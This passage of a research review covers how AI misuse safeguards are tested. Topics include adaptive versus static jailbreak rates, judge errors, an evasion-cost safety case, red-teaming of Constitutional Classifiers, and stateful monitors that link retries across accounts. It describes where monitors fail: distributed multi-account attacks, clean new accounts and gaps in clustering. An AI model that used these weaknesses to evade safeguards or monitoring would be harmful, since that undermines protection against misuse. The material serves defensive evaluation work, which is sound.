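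More recently, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences around a small Qwen model. The success rate averaged 21.7% for the best static attack on each defence and 41.8% for the best adaptive one, with adaptive rates of up to 50% against some defences that had low static rates. But the static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from 40, which the researchers chose because they were vulnerable. Twenty successes in those 40 cases could mean a rate as low as 5% over the full 420, if the attack would have failed in all the others. The study supports the claim that adaptive attacks succeed more often, but it gives little indication of how much more often, and it covers only prompt injection.

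### The gap in recent commercial models

The best evidence on commercial models comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and, in a later round, Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Some attacks applied fixed templates to the request, and others used one persuasive rewording, without feedback from the target. The strongest attack was a search in which an attacking model revised its prompts after seeing the target's replies. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, agreed.

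| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search using the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Same search, only where the model returned some text | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

The search looks 50 times as successful as the templates against Opus 4.8, partly because the study counted attempts differently for the two methods. It applied six templates to every request and counted six attempts, but it counted a whole search, with its many prompts, as one. If each of the 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 came from a different request, the templates succeeded on about 1% of requests. On that basis, the search would be about eight times as successful as the templates against Opus 4.8 and about 23 times as successful against Fable 5. Those gaps are still large, and a developer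 who had run only the templates would have missed nearly all of the problem.

Against both Fable models, just over half of the successes needed only the first of three steps. Each step could involve several prompts, so a person typing by hand would be slower.

The gap between a one-off rewording and the full search varies by model. The one-off rewording reached 87% of the search's success rate against Fable 5.1, 35% against Opus 4.8, and only 8% against Fable 5. No fixed correction could therefore turn a one-attempt score into an estimate of how often a persistent user would succeed.

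Franco tested the models through a programming interface, without the filters and monitoring that a provider might add around a chatbot, so success rates could be lower for ordinary users. They could also be higher for a more skilled attacker, because a fairly small open model carried out the attacks.

### Refusing often is not the same as being hard to break

Fable 5 looks much stronger than Opus 4.8 in the search results, at 5.02% against 8.52%. But across the search and the one-off rewordings together, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 in only 56.1%. When Franco counted only the attempts that drew some text, the two models' rates under search were nearly equal, at 9.74% and 10.13%. Franco concludes that refusal rate and robustness are different quantities, and that most of Fable 5's advantage under search came from declining to engage.

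The advantage still has some value. An empty reply protects people as well as a written refusal does, and a user who keeps getting nothing has to make more attempts. The adjusted comparison is also imperfect, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 replied to different sets of prompts. But the distinction matters when comparing safety scores, because a model can improve its score by refusing more of everything, including harmless requests, without getting better at handling the harmful requests it does engage with.

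The one-off rewordings gave a different result. Among attempts that drew some text, the success rates were 3.07% against Opus 4.8, 0.69% against Fable 5 and 9.50% against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5 was the hardest of the three to break with this attack. A single overall refusal rate could not have shown that a model's lead came mostly from returning no text under one attack and from resisting the request under another.

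### Deciding what counts as a harmful answer

In the experiment that repeated each request 100 times, the attack success rate also depended heavily on how Nguyen and colleagues scored the answers. It was 100% when they searched for refusal phrases, 80% when they used a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50% when they used a language model with written instructions to judge whether the answer was specific and convincing. Some of the answers that passed the phrase search were incoherent text containing scattered words from the request.

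The judges also ranked the attacks differently. Phrase search gave one attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight in the study, while the language model gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read the 50 final answers that one target model gave to this attack and found that 31 merely repeated the request. Another attack scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model, so no judge was consistently the strictest.

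A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones exaggerates the danger, and repeated attempts make the exaggeration worse. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its answers as harmful. A test with one attempt per request reports an attack success rate of about 1%. A test with 100 attempts per request reports about 63%, because each request has 100 chances to produce a false positive. A judge that is accurate enough for a test with one attempt per request can therefore be useless when the test allows many.

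Searching for refusal phrases can also miss harmful answers. Franco read a small sample of confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational preamble, then gave the harmful content anyway.

Better judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Franco's five judges were all recent models from leading companies, yet the share of the same 6,840 suspicious answers that they labeled harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. The ranking also changed with the number of judges' votes required. Over the search and the one-off rewordings combined, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when four votes were needed (8.19% against 5.76%) but slightly better when one was enough (9.91% against 10.39%). Fable 5 did best under every voting rule.

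### What static scores are still good for

A score can be far too optimistic and still put models in the right order. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, checked this with 24 models by comparing their rankings on existing static tests with their rankings on newly generated prompts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models and, ties aside, equals

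τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in the opposite order).

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the overall static safety score, τ was −0.016. That score averages seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains offensive language. With the seven refusal tests alone, τ rose to 0.670, which means that about five in six pairs of models kept their order. A second static suite, HELM Safety, reached 0.600 on the ten models it shared with the study. It also mixes different kinds of tests, but its refusal tests alone gave a slightly lower 0.511, so separating the tests may not always help.

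The models' safety scores held up less well than their ranking. Grok 4 had a static safety score of 97.0% but handled only 68.6% of the new prompts safely. Part of that drop came from prompt selection, because the researchers chose difficult prompts that separated strong models from weak ones. Static scores also cluster near the top. The smallest and largest Gemma 3 models were 1.1 points apart on the static tests and 8.3 points apart on the new prompts, with the larger model doing worse.

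This is a reasonable but limited defence of static rankings. The new prompts were fresh requests, each sent once, so the agreement doesn't show that a static ranking predicts which models withstand a user who tries again after a refusal. The figures from Golchin and Wetter suggest that it may not. Their ten models form 45 pairs. On HarmBench, 21 pairs kept their original order after the first rewriting, 21 reversed it and three were tied, as we would expect if the original ranking carried no information. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash shared the best score before the rewriting and had the two worst afterwards. The original ranking did somewhat better on the other two test sets, where 24 and 28 pairs kept their order.

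Static tests are also cheap and repeatable. Because of the cost, He and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, and Franco abandoned one set of attacks on Fable 5.1. Franco also used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the two earlier models, so some of its apparent weakness may reflect a better attacker. A fixed list avoids this problem and can show that a new version has suddenly become worse at refusing.

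A bad static score is also enough to show that a model has a problem, without an adaptive test. In tests by Golchin and Wetter, a version of Grok 4 gave harmful answers to 36% of the HarmBench requests in their original, blatant wording.

### How adaptive tests can overstate danger

Adaptive tests understate safety if they give the attacker advantages that a real user would lack. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They assumed ample computing power, and in the tests of filters the attacking program could see the filter's confidence score, which a chatbot user normally can't. They accept that filters still stop some unsophisticated attempts. The human attackers in Li and colleagues' study were professionals, and their successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Many refused users would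 give up sooner.

Not every defence fails against adaptive attacks. He and colleagues designed one that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. It is too early to put much weight on this result because the designers chose the attacks, but it shows that a defence can do well on an adaptive test.

The largest omission is that most of these tests never suspend an account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to suspension with probability s. The chance of succeeding before suspension is

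p / (p + s(1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the account closed, a user has about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account, whereas an adaptive test with unlimited attempts would eventually reach a 100% success rate. But a user who can open ten accounts, one after another, has an 84% chance. Which figure is closer to the real danger depends on how hard it is to open another account, which neither a static test nor an unlimited adaptive one measures.

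## How can a safeguard be tested against people who try again?

A test with unlimited attempts can show that a safeguard fails eventually. A provider also needs to know how long that takes and how many people would keep trying for that long. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for estimating both. The method is based on evasion cost, the time a person must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of requests answered. Because evasion cost is measured in time, a developer can add the delay caused by an account closure and compare the total with how long the harmful project would take anyway.

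A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's safety case concerns a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who wants an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so the paper describes a procedure but has no test results.

### Measuring evasion cost

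Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests. The requests should cover each stage of the project, in roughly the proportions a real offender would need. The staff who build the safeguards must not see the set, or they could tune the safeguards to it. If some requests may be too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but has to justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

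Paid testers then try to get the requests answered. They can take the requests in any order, word them however they like and retry without limit. Some are contractors hired for their skill at this work, who receive a wage and a bonus for success. Others take part in a public bounty and are paid only if they succeed. None of them should own shares in the company, since they would then profit from a launch. They can use anything a novice could get hold of, including methods published or sold by others.

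A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the same AI would give without safeguards. Testers see the score and can submit again, at most once every five minutes.

The result is a curve for each tester showing hours spent against requests answered. The curve's shape matters as much as its height. If one tester needs four hours for every answer, and another spends 40 hours finding a method that then works on every request, both have spent 40 hours by the tenth answer. By the hundredth, the first has spent 400 hours and the second about 40.

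The measurement is harder to get right when the developer repairs the safeguards during the test. A tester who finds a hole could use it on the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the developer has closed it. A novice working on a real project can use only a few answers a day, so the developer has more time to react. To compensate for this difference, Clymer and colleagues have the developer update the safeguards every 24 hours or after every three answered requests, whichever comes first.

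### Adding the cost of closed accounts

In the main test, the developer keeps testers' accounts open, because repeatedly closing them would reduce the time testers spend looking for weaknesses in the safeguard and make the results erratic. The developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid detection.

The size of the penalty comes from a separate ban evaluation, in which other testers try to get new accounts despite identity checks. They can't lawfully try everything an offender might, so experts estimate the rest. The ban evaluation thus estimates how hard it is to come back under another name, which an ordinary adaptive test doesn't measure. A developer needs to run it only once for a given set of identity checks.

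### Estimating how many people would persist

Clymer and colleagues convert evasion cost into risk with what they call an uplift model, a calculation of how much harm the AI assistant adds. Its central equation is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests answered so far. Q is the number of answers a novice gets through per day without safeguards, so r/Q is the number of days the work would take if the assistant refused nothing. E(r) is the number of extra days needed to get r answers by evading the safeguards. The functions p_pre(t) and p_post(t) give the chance that a project has succeeded after t days without and with safeguards, respectively. The equation assumes that a person with r answers is equally likely to succeed in either case, but reaches r answers E(r) days later with safeguards.

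In an invented example, a project needs 200 answers and a novice can use 10 a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 0.2 days per answer, E(200) is 40 days and the project takes 60. The equation becomes p_post(60) = p_pre(20). Now suppose that the time people are willing to continue is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, so the share still working after t days is e^(−t/30). About 51% would last 20 days, but only 14% would last 60.

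Account bans would further reduce the share of novices who last. If a novice lost eight accounts and needed two days to replace each one, the project would take 76 days and 8% would last. If each replacement took an hour, the bans would add only one working day and 13% would last.

The developer then calculates the expected harm per year,

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the chance of success averaged over people with different amounts of patience. To find what the assistant adds, the developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts R for a world without it.

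In the May 2025 version of the paper, the equation for the world without the assistant (equation 2) mistakenly uses p_pre, the probability with an *unprotected* assistant. It should use p_none, which the paper defines as the probability for people with no assistant at all. As printed, the calculation could never show that a safeguarded assistant adds risk, because safeguards can only delay a project compared with an unprotected assistant.

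Suppose in the example that 100 people start the project each year and a tenth of those who finish succeed. Without AI, the project takes 90 days, and 5% of people would keep at it that long. The expected number of successes per year is then 0.50 without AI, 5.13 with the unprotected assistant and 1.35 with the safeguarded one. Under the corrected formula, releasing the safeguarded assistant adds about 0.9 successes a year, while the printed formula gives about −3.8, which would mean that the release prevented attacks.

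The developer also has to keep each tester's result separate. If half of all offenders could evade the safeguards with no delay and the other half needed 80 days, the average delay would still be 40 days, but 27% of offenders would persist long enough to finish instead of 14%, because nearly all those who finish are people who faced no delay.

### Red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers

Some published tests already measure attackers' effort, though none of those described here follows the whole procedure. The largest tests were of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic trains on artificial examples written to match a list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced these filters and estimated that testing took thousands of hours. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested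 an implementation of that design and three later designs.

The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets harmful answers to many requests. They tried their methods on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer did, and a method that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

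| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that worked on all eight questions | Discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| One filter that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
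| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the one |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on the final version. They describe it as the most robust of the four, and it had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are too small to establish how the four rank. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, they would produce one or none almost half the time. The questions, the payments and the AI models behind the filters also changed between tests.

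The third system's test results depended heavily on who did the testing. No bounty participant found a method that worked on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks after substantial effort and with automated tools.

It isn't clear which number of hours belongs in the uplift model. The one successful tester needed 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736. In the 20-day example, suppose that a method works on every request once found, although this one did not. If every offender needed 30 hours to find it, or just under four working days, about 45% would last. If instead each hour of searching had a 1 in 1,736 chance of finding it, about 6% would. The second assumption uses the data better because it counts the testers who found nothing. But it also assumes that everyone is equally skilled, and a few highly skilled offenders could be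 much faster.

The uplift model is probably too pessimistic in treating an answer obtained by evasion as equal to one from an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the earlier filters affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An offender who relied on such answers would make more mistakes and might need more answers. The large gap between the two attacks also suggests that better attacks could reduce accuracy less.

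### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the expert time needed to get past safeguards. The Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. Getting answers about biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later, an increase in effort the Institute puts at roughly 40-fold.

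The two times in that comparison measure different tasks, since the ten minutes went on finding and applying a weakness that was already public and the seven hours on developing a new attack. If someone published the new attack, the second system might also be broken in minutes until its developer repaired it. The increase is still progress, because the old public weaknesses evidently no longer worked, but it is weak evidence of how long a novice who can copy a published attack would need.

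The effort needed to break a safeguard also varies widely between systems and subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the Institute's red team, reports that it took about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others'. The Institute also found it much easier to get harmful answers outside biology, which companies defend more heavily than most other subjects. More capable models were not consistently harder to break. Across the models in one public contest, a measure of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

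In spring 2026, the Institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify the final version. The six hours and the earlier seven don't form a trend because the subjects and systems were different. The testers sometimes automate their attempts. In a demonstration described in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, an unnamed chatbot first refused a request about a biological weapon, then complied after thousands of automated prompts.

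Seven hours is much longer than ten minutes, but it adds little to a project of several weeks. In the 20-day example, a one-time delay of seven hours lowers the share of people who last from 51% to 50%. If a novice needed ten times as long as an expert, the share would be 38%. A universal jailbreak therefore removes most of the delay that safeguards are supposed to create, unless the provider detects and fixes it or keeps closing the accounts that use it.

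### Effort in money and computing time

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran 1,500 automated attacks against each of four leading models, using combinations of publicly documented techniques. A working universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, the lowest of the four, and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those two above $14,200.

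The $14,200 figure is a minimum for one basic method, so a person with more money could still fail, and a skilled person could succeed with less. It is also within the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice. The ranking of the four models is more informative than the dollar amounts, because all four were tested with the same kind of search.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that one part of the company's automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. The attacking programs could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which users can't. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit security flaws, and OpenAI added measures against them. Four outside companies also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The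 account of their work doesn't give the number of hours they spent, so readers can't use it to estimate how much effort evasion takes or judge how strong the evidence is. Finding no such jailbreak would be much weaker evidence after 20 hours of testing than after 2,000.

### What a test report should disclose

The Institute has published general guidance in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, five principles that form a step-by-step plan. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could follow it:

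1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, and by whom.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, using capable and well-motivated testers.
4. Keep testing after release, and respond to what the tests find.
5. Put the evidence together in an argument that other people can check.

An outsider can judge the third step only if the developer explains how it ran the tests. A report should cover at least the following points.

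| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The limit per request, and whether testers could automate them | The final system of Cunningham and colleagues received about 114 attempts per hour of testing, far more than most users would type |
| Feedback | What testers saw after a failure | Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked them |
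| Account bans | Whether bans applied, and how much time each one cost | Without this, a reader can't tell how far a user would get before losing access |
| Testers | Their number, experience, pay and tools | Experts broke a system that had withstood the bounty participants |
| Judge | Who or what graded the answers, and the threshold for harm | FAR.AI calls a method universal if it works on over three quarters of requests in one domain, while other tests use a different standard |
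| Results | Success by number of attempts and by hours spent, including testers who failed | An average over successful testers leaves out most of the effort |

Success by number of attempts describes the danger from someone who sends requests with a program, while success by hour is more relevant to a person who stops to read each reply and think about it. OpenAI reports some of the by-attempt results for GPT-6 Astra. In its test, automated attackers adapt to the model's replies, and for a budget of n attempts the model passes only if all n fail. The test covers the model without the filters around it.

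The report should also give the rate at which the same safeguards refuse harmless requests, because a system that refused everything would be impossible to evade. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final version on real traffic for a month and found it would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original design. A developer can disclose this without publishing any of the wordings that got past the safeguards.

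### Uncertain inputs and quick harms

The uplift model is very sensitive to how long people persist, which nobody has measured and experts have to guess. With the example's mean of 30 days, safeguards reduce the share of people who persist long enough to finish from 51% to 14%. With a mean of 10 days, they reduce it from 14% to 0.2%, and with a mean of 90 days, only from 80% to 51%. The same safeguards cut the number of people who finish by a factor of 4, 55 or 1.6, respectively. Chat logs don't help much in estimating persistence, because a user who leaves after one refusal probably wasn't weeks into a dangerous project.

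Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They recommend cautious estimates but warn that too much caution produces false alarms and burdens companies needlessly. A sensible use of the model is to try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. Uncertainty about patience matters less if the estimated risk is acceptable at a mean of 90 days than if it is acceptable only at 10, because in the second case the decision depends on a guess about patience.

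The method works worst for harms that need only a few answers. Suppose five answers are enough, at the same rates as before. The project then takes half a day without safeguards and a day and a half with them, and the share of users who persist to the end falls only from 98% to 95%. Because delay alone deters so few people, the developer needs safeguards that stop even the first answers to such requests.

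The result also depends on what the developer assumes would happen without its assistant. An offender refused by one chatbot can try another, and according to FAR.AI's figures, some are far easier to break. Including a poorly protected rival with similar abilities in the comparison makes the developer's own contribution to risk look small, even if its safeguards are weak. If the rival is left out, the model overstates how many people good safeguards would stop. Developers should report both results.

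### Methods shared after release

The time needed to evade a safeguard can collapse in a day if someone publishes a working method. In the example, E(r) falls from 40 days to almost zero, and the share who last is again 51%. An offender can use the method without the skill needed to find it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that a draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, therefore scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to use. The scheme covers cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it while comments are still open.

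Testing before release can't rule out a universal jailbreak, because far more people will try to find one afterwards. Testers found none in 1,736 hours against the final version of Constitutional Classifiers, but that result is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about one per 580 hours. If 1,000 people of similar skill then spent ten hours each, they could find as many as 17.

Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer estimate the risk before release and keep testing for as long as the assistant is available. Testers search the internet for new methods and may buy them on black markets, as an offender could. The developer adds the testers' findings to the uplift model. If risk is forecast to rise above the agreed limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

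The argument for allowing a month is that large projects take time. A published method speeds up the people already at work, but they don't all finish at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, and the risk took three months to cross the limit. With those inputs, a one-month response leaves a two-month margin. They acknowledge that the month is arbitrary and would be too long if a method let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

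The margin depends on the length of the project. In the 20-day example, a person who started on the day a method leaked could finish ten days before the deadline. The simulation also assumes that the leak doesn't change how many people try, or when, which is doubtful because news of an easy method could attract people who would never have searched for one themselves.

The month is useful only if the developer notices the problem and can repair it. The developer may not hear about a method that circulates privately, and then the deadline never starts. A quick repair also needs a new test, because a change that blocks the known attack may leave a close variant working. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI made repairs, but the Institute could not confirm that the final version worked.

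## Can software catch repeated attempts by watching a user's history?

A stateful monitor stores a user's earlier requests. If the user sends 40 versions of a refused request, each failed attempt can make the next one easier to recognise.

Suppose that one user in 1,000 wants harmful answers, and that a monitor flags 10% of that user's messages and 1% of everyone else's. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by ten. After one flag on a first message, the odds are about 1 to 100. If a user's first three messages all draw flags, the odds are about even. Messages without a flag lower the odds, so someone with three flags in 30 messages has about a 7% chance of being malicious.

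This calculation treats the flags as independent, which they often aren't. A crime novelist who asks about poisons every day will draw flags every day for the same innocent reason. The tenth flag adds almost no evidence to the first, so a good monitor has to do more than count flags.

### From repeated images to repeated requests

The idea comes from work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who take over a classifier offered as an online service and make it do other work for them. These attackers can't see inside the classifier, so they have to send it many nearly identical images and learn from the results, which ordinary customers rarely do.

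The detector, based on a 2020 design by other researchers, converts each incoming image into a short list of numbers and stores the list. Similar images get similar numbers. The detector measures the average distance between a new image's list and the k closest stored lists. If the distance is below a threshold, the service blocks the account and the attacker has to open another. The defence worked well in the experiments, but less well when the attacker needed fewer queries.

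The detector can't raise an alarm until it has stored k images, so the first k attempts carry no risk of detection. If a chatbot monitor needed ten stored messages before it could act, a user with a 2% chance of success per attempt would have an 18% chance of succeeding before the monitor could raise an alarm.

Language makes detection harder. Two versions of a request can have the same purpose but share hardly any words, so the software has to compare meanings. Repetition is also normal in a chat, even when nobody has refused anything, so software that relied on similarity alone would flag too many innocent people. The monitors for language models described below therefore also score how suspicious each message is.

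### Which comes first, the answer or the ban?

Whether memory helps depends on a race between success and detection. Say that each attempt has a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer, a 10% chance of drawing a flag, and an 88% chance of neither. If p is the chance of success, f the chance of a flag, and the provider closes the account at the m-th flag, the user's chance of succeeding first is

1 − (f / (p + f))^m.

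Banning the account at the first flag limits the user's chance of getting a request through to 17%, as in the earlier example of account suspension, and banning it at the third limits that chance to 42%. A ban also takes up the user's time and, unlike a stricter filter, ends the attempts on that account.

| Rule | Eventual success if 10% of attempts draw a flag | If 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at first flag | 17% | 6% |
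| Ban at third flag | 42% | 18% |
| Ban at third flag, five accounts in succession | 94% | 62% |
| No ban | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

The five accounts undo most of the benefit because each starts with a clean record. If the provider knew they all belonged to one person, the third flag would end the attempts and the chance would stay at 42%.

The formula also assumes that flags take effect immediately. If a monitor reads stored conversations overnight, someone who makes 50 attempts in an evening has a 64% chance of succeeding before any ban.

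Banning at the first flag looks good in the table because the table leaves out harmless users. If the monitor flags 1% of harmless messages at random, 63% of harmless users have at least one flag after 100 messages, and 8% have at least three. After 300 messages, 58% have at least three. A provider that never let flags expire would eventually ban most of its long-term customers, so the monitor has to account for how many messages the flags came from, how recent they are and what the user asked for.

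### Keeping the most suspicious messages

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for monitors that follow individual users. The test covers harmful projects in which each message looks harmless by itself. This is a different problem from rewording a refused request, but both require the monitor to connect several messages.

The researchers needed questions that safety-trained models refuse, capable models can answer and weak models can't. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. They compared messages derived from these questions with messages derived from similar questions that leading models answer freely. The harmless messages therefore covered much the same subjects as the harmful ones, which makes the test demanding.

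The study measured detection by AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a small guard model, reached 0.60 on single messages. Training it on messages of the same type raised its AUC to 0.76.

The stateful version scores every message a user sends and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious. A language model then classifies the user as harmful or not, based on these messages together. If the user is classified as harmful, the service refuses their later requests. In the tests, simulated users had histories of 10 to 400 messages.

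Reading the stored messages together raised the AUC of the specially trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. The AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general model without that training, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Both models were given the same evidence, so a monitor seems to need a fairly capable model to make use of a history.

A simpler version that kept only the most recent messages worked well when about half the messages were harmful, but failed when most were harmless. Keeping the most suspicious messages instead worked better when most were harmless, but false positives still rose considerably. This is a serious weakness because most people who misuse a chatbot also use it for harmless things.

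The experiment built each user's history from randomly drawn messages, so the histories lacked the continuity of a real person's. It also assumed that the provider could trace every message to the right user.

### Connecting suspicious requests across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped the assumption that one person uses one account. Their monitor groups requests by meaning, whoever sent them, and it works while users wait. For each new request, it goes through five steps:

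1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of related requests. It puts the request in the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
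4. The cluster stores the request with its score and discards duplicates.
5. If the new request has a high score, or the cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other accounts, a language model reads the request next to the most suspicious earlier ones and allows or refuses it.

A cluster has enough evidence to trigger the closer reading when its highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and enough of them are individually above a minimum. If the threshold were 1.8, for instance, four requests that each scored 0.5 would trigger it, though none would have alone.

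The clusters also keep the monitor fast, because it compares each new request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every stored conversation. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, since only a few reached the fifth step.

The researchers tested the monitor on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. They hid 50 simulated cyberattacks, each spread over several accounts, among ordinary records of coding and web tasks. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. A harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

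| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, lower threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, lower threshold | 85% | 9.01% |

At the heavier traffic level, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more attack campaigns at the same false-alarm rate. The test included only 50 attacks, so the difference is about five attacks, and repeating the test with fresh background traffic doesn't add new ones. The comparison at 85% recall is more impressive because the stateful monitor interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

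The stateful monitor also caught campaigns earlier. In one comparison at the heavier traffic level, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 with the standard monitor to 25.4 with the stateful one. The paper doesn't clearly give the standard monitor's false-positive rate at that setting, so a difference in thresholds may account for part of the gain.

The false-positive rates are too high for a monitor that refuses requests on its own. In a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, a rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations, and a rate of 4.30% would interrupt about 1,170. Cunningham and colleagues' final filter would have refused 0.05% of real requests, which is a much lower rate, although it counts requests rather than conversations. Brown and colleagues also report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows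 very large, and a popular chatbot probably handles far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

### Ordinary jailbreaks leave traces too

In the exercise most relevant to people who rephrase refused requests, six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Unlike ordinary users, they could see the monitor's scores and clusters.

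The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as the coordinated attacks it was designed for. Testers who had found a promising approach tried variants of it in new sessions, often under a new name, and the monitor could examine several related attempts where a standard monitor would have seen only one. It flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flag rate rose as the text passed about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), then stopped rising.

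This is encouraging evidence that retries make people easier to detect, even across accounts. But it isn't a controlled comparison, because requests with a lot of related activity may have differed in other ways from those with little, and the monitor changed during the exercise. The monitor also caught only 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in one family of attacks, which targeted the monitor itself.

The testers found two general weaknesses. Related attempts sometimes ended up in different clusters, which delayed the closer reading, and ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems, but they say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

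### When a flag comes in time

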